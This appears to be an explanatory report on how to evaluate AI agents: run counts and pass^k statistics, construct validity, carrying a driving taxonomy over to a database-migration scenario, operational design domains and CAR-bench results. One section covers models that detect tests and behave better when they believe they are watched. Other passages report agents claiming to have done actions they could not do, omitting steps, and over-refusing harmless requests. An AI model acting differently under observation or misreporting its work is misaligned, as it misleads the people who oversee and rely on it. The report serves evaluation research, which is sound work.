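Even locating an error requires a convention for how steps are numbered and which step to mark. The models' answers matched the key exactly in only 9% to 15% of the 400 cases, but were within one step of it in 77% to 94%. The models may have numbered steps from 1 when the key's numbering started at 0, or marked the result that revealed the error instead of the action that caused it, which was the step marked in the key.

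### How many runs are enough

Even a correct label describes only one run, so a single success is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that books trips correctly 90% of the time will get eight bookings in a row right only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

A long series of runs without failures also doesn't prove that failures are rare. The 3/n limit for crash-free miles applies here too, so 30 perfect runs rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 perfect runs.

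In practice, testers have to estimate the chance of k successes in a row from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of one task, an estimate that is right on average is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of k-run groups that contain only successes. With 27 successes in 30 runs and k = 8, the result is 38%. Raising 27/30 to the eighth power instead gives 43%, but that method overestimates, on average, the true chance that all eight runs succeed.

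This calculation has to be done separately for each task, because agents with the same average success rate can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. If an agent always passes half its tasks and never passes the rest, it has a 50% chance of passing a randomly chosen task four times in a row. If it has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task, that chance is about 6%.

Real results can lie between these extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Of the total variance in its scores, 0.143 came from differences between tasks and 0.040 from differences between runs of the same task. With m tasks and r runs of each, the standard error of its average score would be

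√(0.143/m + 0.040/(m × r))

For 87 tasks, this is 4.6 percentage points with one run each and 4.2 with five. Running twice as many tasks once each would reduce it to 3.2, so adding tasks improves an estimate of the average more than repeating them does. Repeated runs are still needed to find out which tasks an agent performs reliably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats scenarios as a further level above tasks. This suits tests built as variations on a few scenarios, because even a hundred versions of the Copenhagen booking would show little about how an agent repairs software.

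Comparing agents requires even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 85%, a tester needs about 680 independent runs of each agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that many published improvements are small enough to be noise. It also finds that results vary even when the setting that controls a model's randomness is zero.

### What separate abilities would look like

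Reliable scores may still not measure what they are named for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. One way to check this is to see which test results correlate.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Suppose a tester measures planning and self-monitoring in many agents, using both written questions and live tasks. The numbers below illustrate three possible patterns of correlations.

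| Pair of tests | Separate abilities | One general ability | Mostly the test format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning questions and planning tasks | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Planning questions and self-monitoring questions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Planning questions and self-monitoring tasks | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The categories are valid only if scores on tests of the same ability correlate across formats, and correlate more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities. A high correlation between two planning tests is not enough, because a single general ability would also produce it.

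*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for these patterns in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, though its main analysis excluded eight of the benchmarks. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as tests of the same capability. Across three of the paper's categories, a shared scoring format predicted similar results about twice as strongly as a shared subject. The clearest divide was between benchmarks graded by a language model and all the others. Testers who use one model to judge planning, commitment and self-monitoring could therefore create a correlation between the three sets of scores. Scoring at least some of the tests by program would help to detect this.

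Refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones did separate clearly. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to wrongly refuse more harmless ones. Researchers had designed the tests of wrongful refusal to catch a failure that the other tests missed. A test of commitment similarly needs both tempting offers and good reasons to change. The separation suggests that propensities may be easier to tell apart than capabilities.

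Other studies also find one dominant factor, which explains 79% of the variation in scores in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). But the number of factors depends on the tests and models. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports evidence of a second factor that separates models strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

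A dominant factor doesn't prove that planning and self-monitoring are the same ability. Among children aged 4 to 16, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer and larger models similarly improve at most things at once. A tester can allow for this with a partial correlation:

r(x, y given g) = [r(x, y) − r(x, g) × r(y, g)] / √[(1 − r(x, g)²) × (1 − r(y, g)²)]

If planning and self-monitoring correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability, the correlation between them falls to 0.17 after controlling for general ability. Estimating such correlations requires many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested up to 22 models and found a correlation of 0.72 between two safety tests after controlling for general knowledge, but the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

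Low correlations can mislead too, because noise in the scores weakens any correlation between them. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.8 but their tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected correlation between the scores is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.51. So before concluding that two abilities are separate, a tester has to show that each test gives similar results when repeated.

No published study seems to measure planning, both kinds of commitment, and self-monitoring in the same agents by several methods. Of these, self-monitoring has the best evidence of being separate from general ability. Cacioli found almost no correlation between models' accuracy and their tendency to withdraw wrong answers, but that result came from single questions and may not apply to agents carrying out tasks.

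### Does answering questions about driving go with driving?

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares the two formats directly. It put 14,000 questions about traffic scenes to 15 open models that can process images. The questions covered perception (such as counting vehicles), memory (combining information from several cameras or moments) and reasoning (such as predicting what another road user will do). The same models then drove a simulated car in 100 scenarios. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

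| | Memory questions | Reasoning questions | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception questions | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Memory questions | | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning questions | | | 0.42 |

Models that answered the questions better tended to drive better, but their answers were a poor substitute for a driving test. Qwen3-VL 32B, for example, came second on the questions and fifth in driving. With only 15 models, the correlation with driving could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 for perception and from about −0.1 to 0.8 for reasoning, so the results can't show that perception matters more than reasoning.

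The reasoning score is also less informative than it looks. It combines two kinds of question, and on one of them every model scored between 44% and 50%, so small differences decided the ranking. The driving scores, which multiply progress, safety and efficiency, have a similar problem. The best model, Gemma-3 27B, averaged only 12.6 points on a scale that apparently runs to 100, and the median was 1.1. Much of the ranking therefore compares models that could barely drive. Much stronger general-purpose models now exist.

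The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on the kinds of question where it lagged furthest behind, without training it to drive. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 4.9 after training on perception, 5.2 after memory, 4.6 after reasoning and 8.0 after all three. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that training on the questions can help a model drive. But the three kinds of training helped by similar amounts, so the benefit may come from extra practice with traffic scenes in general. The researchers could test this by training the model on the same quantity of driving images with questions unrelated to these abilities.

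### One failure with several causes

Overlapping labels can also make separate abilities look like one. Several failures on the cone course had more than one cause, and the 281 errors in Jia and colleagues' test set averaged two labels each. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 often told a customer it would do something and then never did it. They counted this both as failing to match words with actions and as failing to respect the customer's wishes.

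If an agent buys an expensive flight too early and never adds up the total, a judge may record failures of both planning and self-monitoring. Agents that do this often will score badly on both, so the scores will correlate even if better planning alone would have prevented every failure.

A partial remedy is to allow several labels and record separately which error came first, which one made failure unavoidable, and what harm followed. Two people should label a sample independently, because rules that seem clear often turn out to be ambiguous in practice.

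Rerunning the task with one difficulty removed gives stronger evidence. A tester could help the agent plan by showing all the prices at the start, or help it monitor itself by displaying a running total. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Help given | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| All prices at the start | 15 |
| Running total | 20 |
| Both | 5 |

The price list prevents 25 failures, the running total prevents 20, and together they prevent 35. If neither kind of help causes new failures and no failure needs both to prevent it, then there are 10 failures (25 + 20 − 35) that either one would have prevented on its own. Those ten have two causes in a practical sense, so it would be arbitrary to label them as failures of only planning or only self-monitoring. Real runs vary by chance, so a tester would need several hundred runs under each condition to estimate such a small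 overlap.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects a test may behave unusually well because someone will check its work, or carelessly because no real customer will suffer. In both cases, its score is a poor guide to what it will do in real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent runs and asked which came from tests. The models' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best, and companies have since released stronger models.

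These results show what models can recognise when asked, which is different from suspecting a test while doing a task. Models may also rely on superficial clues. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the best open model scored only 0.62 when tests and ordinary requests had similar formats, and some models did no better than guessing.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of them. In eight open models, however, adding remarks about being tested to the written reasoning, or removing them, changed the answers only slightly.

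Agents may find tests of commitment and self-monitoring especially easy to recognise as tests, because the scenarios depend on odd events such as a tempting offer at the moment of payment or a false confirmation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that suspicion depended on how plausible the task was and disappeared when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on one's own thinking. An instruction to "monitor your progress carefully" could therefore both prompt an agent to check its work and reveal that someone is testing whether it does.

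Suppose an agent checks its reservations in 80% of runs when it suspects a test and in 40% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in half of the evaluation runs, it will score 60%, but customers may see a rate closer to 40%.

Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A tester can make the task more plausible by copying the wording, mistakes and interruptions of real requests, and can leave out any instruction to reflect. The tester can also tell the agent in half the runs that it is being tested. If the agent checks its reservations much more often in those runs, the original score probably depends on what it believes about its situation. If its behaviour doesn't change, the agent may be indifferent to tests, or it may have suspected one all along. To tell these apart, the tester can compare the results with records of real bookings, where false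 confirmations are rare but agents still have to decide whether to check.

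## How a driving taxonomy is carried over to other tasks

A tester who has good scenarios for driving or booking trips may next have to test an agent that does something else. The method of building scenarios, the list of competencies, and the scores could each carry over to the new task, but each needs its own evidence. The method could suit office work even if none of the competencies on a driving list did. An agent's driving score might predict nothing about its office work, even if the same method produced both tests.

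### Rewriting a lane change for an office agent

Suppose a company has to move 120,000 customer and order records from an old database to a new one on a Sunday night, because staff will start using the new one at 08:00 on Monday. An agent copies 500 records a minute, so the copying takes four hours. Checking the copies takes an hour. If something goes wrong, switching back to the old database takes another hour.

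Shinde and colleagues specify a lane change with five fields, and the same fields can describe this job.

| Field | Moving the records |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company has scheduled the move and a manager has approved it |
| Entry and exit | *Entry:* a backup exists, and enough time remains to copy, check and, if necessary, restore. *Exit:* every record is in the new database exactly once and unchanged, and nobody is still editing the old one. *Second exit:* the old database is back in use with nothing lost, and the manager knows |
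| What the agent must detect | Edits by staff during the copying, rejected records, changes in copying speed, other programs using either database |
| Metrics | Records lost, duplicated or altered; minutes during which staff can't work; actions without approval |
| Sensitivity to conditions | A slow connection or a large number of records raises the time needed. Sensitive data raise the number of steps that need approval |

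A car needs a large enough gap in the traffic before it changes lanes, and the agent needs a large enough gap in time:

time until 08:00 ≥ copying time + checking time + restoring time

The three times add up to six hours, so the agent has to start by 02:00. A slow connection increases the time the agent needs, just as rain increases the minimum gap for a car. At half the speed, copying takes eight hours instead of four, so the agent has to start by 22:00.

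Other parts of the specification need more than rewording. The lane-change version has no criterion for when a car should give up halfway and go back, but the record move needs one, because an agent that stops halfway leaves some of the records in each database. Comfort, one of the four headings for driving criteria, has no literal counterpart. The nearest equivalent is probably how long staff wait for their records.

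### Three scenarios from the specification

In the scenarios below, the agent starts at 22:00 and must record its plan. The manager is asleep but has authorised the agent to restore the old database if the move can't finish on time.

| Competency | Situation | Conditions to vary | To pass, the agent must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Each order refers to a customer number. The new database may give customers new numbers, and it shows the list linking old and new numbers only once, just after importing the customers | Whether the numbers change; whether the manual explains this or only a trial import reveals it; whether the agent can undo an import | Record a plan that would move everything on time in at least 90% of the cases it had reason to expect |
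| Commitment to a plan | At midnight, a notice says that the new database will accept only 400 records a minute until noon, or only 100 | The new speed; how many records the agent has already copied | Carry on at 400. At 100, restore the old database before 08:00 and tell the manager |
| Self-monitoring | The new database reports success but has cut the last digit off 240 phone numbers | The number of damaged records, including none; whether an error message appears | Find the damage before closing the old database, then repair or report it. Leave an undamaged import alone |

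The planning criterion covers several cases because an agent could import the customers before reading the manual and still succeed if the numbers happened to stay the same. A program can detect such lucky successes by replaying the recorded plan with and without new numbers. Varying the room prices serves a similar purpose in the Copenhagen task.

In the commitment scenario, the agent has copied 60,000 records by midnight. At 400 a minute, the rest take two and a half hours, and the agent finishes checking at 03:30. At 100 a minute, they take ten hours, which is too long, so an agent that always continues past the halfway point fails. The tester should also run a version that delays the notice until only 10,000 records remain. Those take only 1 hour and 40 minutes even at 100 a minute, so the agent should finish the job, and one that always turns back at the lower speed fails.

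For self-monitoring, the tester can work out whether a check was thorough or merely lucky. If a share q of the records is damaged and the agent inspects n records at random, then

chance of finding damage = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is 240/120,000, or 0.2%. Inspecting 100 records gives only an 18% chance of finding any of the damage, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500 records. An agent that compares every phone number in the two databases will find all the damage, and the comparison takes little compute.

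So the method can describe office work, but that is weak evidence that it's worth the effort. Nobody seems to have checked whether scenarios built this way reveal more faults than ordinary office tests. Liu and colleagues could take realistic values for their driving tests from recorded traffic, but there seems to be no similar public record of how often database imports slow down or damage data, so a company would have to start from its own logs.

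### What the driving list takes for granted

The list of competencies carries over much less well, because the whole list relies on features of roads that offices lack. A few items have loose counterparts. For example, staying inside a depot's boundary resembles working only in permitted folders. But nothing in an office resembles keeping a following distance.

Driving has a shared traffic code. A car that learns to obey stop signs can do so on almost every road in the country, but each company has its own rules about who may approve a refund or delete a record. Even within driving, the rules for roads did not carry over directly to freight yards, where a site's own rules apply alongside traffic law. Docking a truck also differs in what counts as success. It is the only behaviour on the list for which Shinde and colleagues rate efficiency about as important as safety, and it ends with the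 truck handing over control. They found almost no published tests for freight yards, so the part of driving that most resembles an office is the least developed.

Driving also takes place in continuous time and space. If a car changes lanes safely with gaps of three and four seconds, it will probably manage with three and a half, so a few tests can cover a range of conditions. Small differences matter more in software. An import may work for thousands of records and then fail on an apostrophe in a surname. But a car keeps moving while its software computes the next action, whereas most office systems stay the same until the agent acts, unless a deadline passes or someone else makes an edit.

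A car in trouble can usually stop somewhere safe, but stopping may be dangerous for an office agent that is halfway through moving records. Software can often return to an earlier state, which a car can't do after a collision, though some actions, such as emailing every customer, can't be undone. A plan for stopping an office agent safely therefore has to specify what the agent should undo, what it should leave alone and whom it should tell.

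### Drawing a boundary around a software agent

The operational design domain (ODD) is the hardest feature to replace. Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent writes in VentureBeat that the "road" for a digital agent is the entire internet, where websites change overnight. Falconer considers defining a safe boundary for such an agent one of the biggest unsolved problems, and recommends giving agents a limited set of tools, data sources and actions.

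*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines the boundary for any computing system as the requirements, constraints and context its makers built it for. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, argues that all uses of AI would benefit from stated domains, partly because developers could then work out what data they need to detect that a system has left its domain. Both ideas are broad enough to fit the record move, but neither specifies which conditions a tester should list.

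*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use, so each intended use needs its own assessment, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The categories help an assessor think of possible harms, but most are too coarse for an agent to use when deciding whether its next action is allowed.

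Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, come closer to that. They define a domain for agents that defend computer networks, as a set of permitted combinations:

domain ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

The symbol ⊆ means that the domain contains only some of the possible combinations. The following values come from their example for one company.

| Dimension | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
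|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and isolated accounts | Critical accounts and services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Observing, raising an alert, slowing traffic, isolating one machine | Revoking passwords across the whole organisation |

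The boundary can move. For example, strong signs of ransomware combined with a recent integrity check may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a machine that is normally off limits.

One of Kang and colleagues' scenarios could easily involve the record move. A security agent sees a program renaming large numbers of files on an important server, takes it for ransomware and cuts the server off. The program was carrying out an approved migration, and customers lose the service because of the agent's mistake. In the worked audit, the agent's logs, human oversight and recovery all pass, but the boundary fails because the company never told the agent about the migration. Kang and colleagues recommend that an agent go back to asking a person whenever its information about planned changes is missing or out of date. The audit applies their rules to an imagined case and does not measure a working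 system.

They also measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time. Suppose staff respond within five minutes to 47 of 50 alerts during the day (94%), but to only 12 of 40 at night (30%). A company might reasonably exclude irreversible actions from the agent's domain at night. For emergencies, they want people to have at least two independent ways to halt the agent, and require staff to rehearse undoing its actions. If a rehearsal fails, the agent loses its authority to act alone until a new test succeeds.

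A program can look up all four dimensions before each action, which is easier than judging fog from a camera image. But this kind of boundary describes only what an agent is allowed to do, while a car's ODD is also supposed to describe what the car can do well. The two can differ. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that could cross a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. It is more worrying for a tester when the company permits an agent to move the records but nobody has shown that it can. A full domain for the record move would need both the permissions and a range of conditions, such as database sizes and copying speeds, in which the agent has passed its tests.

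Kang and colleagues point out further differences from driving. Harm can spread to many customers and suppliers at once, the agent depends on other companies' software, and attackers may tamper with the logs and safeguards.

### An assistant in the car that does not drive

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), of BMW and Augsburg University, built CAR-bench to test in-car voice assistants, whose work falls between driving and office work. The assistant plans routes, finds charging stations, sends emails and opens windows, but a person does the driving. In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) treat the ability to drive and the ability to interpret and pursue people's goals as separate dimensions, so a car can be strong in one and weak in the other.

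The assistant has 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as getting the user's confirmation before it sends an email. A language model plays the user. The benchmark has three types of task:

- In 100 ordinary tasks, the assistant has everything it needs, for example to change the destination to Paris and add a charging stop.
- In 90 impossible tasks, the researchers have removed a tool, a tool's setting or a piece of data. To pass, the assistant must admit that it can't do what the user wants.
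- In 50 ambiguous tasks, the request has several meanings. If the car's stored preferences settle the matter, the assistant must use them without asking. Otherwise, it must ask.

The ordinary tasks are scored on process as well as outcome. An assistant fails if it opens the wrong window and then closes it, because the unexpected movement could distract the driver.

Each model tried every task three times. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of tasks the model passed at least once, and the second is the percentage it passed all three times.

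| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93 / 80 | 71 / 48 | 68 / 46 |
| GPT-5 | 88 / 66 | 82 / 60 | 68 / 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 / 61 | 81 / 57 | 70 / 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 / 67 | 74 / 52 | 66 / 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 / 57 | 45 / 31 | 46 / 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 / 36 | 60 / 37 | 28 / 12 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 42 / 26 | 32 / 11 | 16 / 12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model on ordinary and ambiguous tasks but came fourth on impossible ones, where GPT-5 did best. A model's score on one competency therefore poorly predicted its score on another, even in the same car with the same tools. Some of the gaps are small, since ten percentage points on the ambiguous tasks is only five tasks. The strongest of these models now have much stronger successors.

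Kirmayr and colleagues examined failures by GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 most often failed by acting before it had the necessary information, which accounted for about 80% of its persistent failures on ordinary tasks and 90% on ambiguous ones. For instance, it often chose the fastest route even though the rules required it to present the alternatives first. On impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often didn't mention a step it couldn't take, such as a compulsory weather check before opening the sunroof.

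The simulated user also caused some failures. A check of GPT-5's five attempts at each task found 6 ordinary, 8 impossible and 4 ambiguous tasks that it would have passed every time if the user had made no mistakes. The consistency figures are therefore somewhat too low.

CAR-bench supports carrying over the driving taxonomy's method more than its list of behaviours. Removing one tool from a working task resembles disabling one of a car's sensors to see which maneuvers it stops making, but none of the 21 driving behaviours appears in CAR-bench. Premature commitment appears both in CAR-bench and on the cone course, so that category seems useful in more than one setting, though the causes may differ. CAR-bench tasks need at most nine actions, so they provide little evidence about long plans or promises.

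### Do scores in one domain predict another?

The strongest evidence that scores can carry over is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, where 0 means no demand and 5 or more means very high demand. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the demand of 4 on the second scale exceeds its ability of 2.

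For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a program to predict from these demands whether the model would succeed. The programs' average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks, all well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which are now several generations old.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. In the 2025 version, the predictions for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, so the 88% may be an AUROC rather than the share of correct predictions.

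It is less clear whether this works for agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their questions require interaction or adapting a decision to new information. *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales, lists one for knowing what one knows but none for planning or commitment. The method does separate length from difficulty. Ten easy sums graded as one question are harder to get entirely right than a single sum, but they don't require more mathematical ability. In an agent's work, however, an early mistake can also make later steps harder, while a mistake in one sum doesn't affect the others.

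*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores on agent benchmarks directly from short questions. For each of four benchmarks, it selected about 100 questions from 19 ordinary tests and weighted them so that a model's answers estimated its score as an agent. Across 14 models, the estimates were off by less than 4 percentage points on average and ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly. This cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

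That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the questions and the agent tasks draw on the same abilities. The method picks the questions that best track the scores of models already tested on the agent benchmark, so it can't predict results in a field where nobody has tested any agents. Three of the four benchmarks involve software, so the study provides little evidence about moving from software to other fields, such as customer service.

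Even within software, predicting results on a new benchmark is hard. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimated an agent's chance of solving a task as

σ(model's ability + harness's ability − task's difficulty)

For new pairings of familiar models and harnesses, this gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. When trained on three coding benchmarks and tested on a fourth, the best versions reached only 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 for the same kind of formula trained with those results included. The weak point was the estimate of the new tasks' difficulty, which a program had to make from their descriptions and solutions. The good results for new pairings suggest that the contributions of model and harness are mostly additive, even though Liu and Han found individual pairings that did unusually well or badly.

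Some results are much less favourable to transfer. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general tests, such as mathematics and knowledge, and four agent benchmarks. Being better at mathematics probably doesn't make a model a worse agent. When all the models compared already do well on a general test, small differences in their scores may simply reflect how their developers trained them. But this comparison is still the one that matters to someone choosing between strong models.

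Kirmayr and colleagues report results for xLAM-2-32B, a model whose developers trained it on runs of τ-bench. On a single attempt, it passed 38% of the ordinary CAR-bench tasks, which resemble τ-bench, and GPT-OSS-120B passed 39%. On the impossible tasks, xLAM passed 24% and GPT-OSS passed 45%. Training on τ-bench seems to have helped xLAM with similar tasks but not with recognising its limits.

Whether two tests rank models similarly may depend more on how similar their content is than on whether they use questions or actions. *AgentVQA* (2026) asks models questions about images from agents' work. Its model rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with those from three general tests, but its spatial planning questions ranked 12 models much as an interactive test of physical tasks did, with a correlation of 0.895.

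Rankings also carry over better than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict results on eight agent benchmarks from a selection of their tasks. Under stricter tests, predicted rankings stayed accurate, while predicted scores became much less accurate. A company could therefore have some confidence that if one agent outperforms another on similar work, it will also be better at moving the company's records, but not that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on similar work will do so on the records.

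The research group METR compares domains by an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar growth in time horizons across fields including self-driving and computer use, though it calls the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expects the horizons themselves to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a system that can do a day's work in one field might complete only tasks of a few minutes in another.

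None of these studies measures whether commitment or self-monitoring carries over from one kind of work to another. A tester could check this for commitment by giving the same agents both the delayed Copenhagen flight task and the slow database task, then comparing their commitment scores. The booking score would add information only if it predicted the database score better than the agents' overall success rates do. The test would need many agents, because with 20, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.77.
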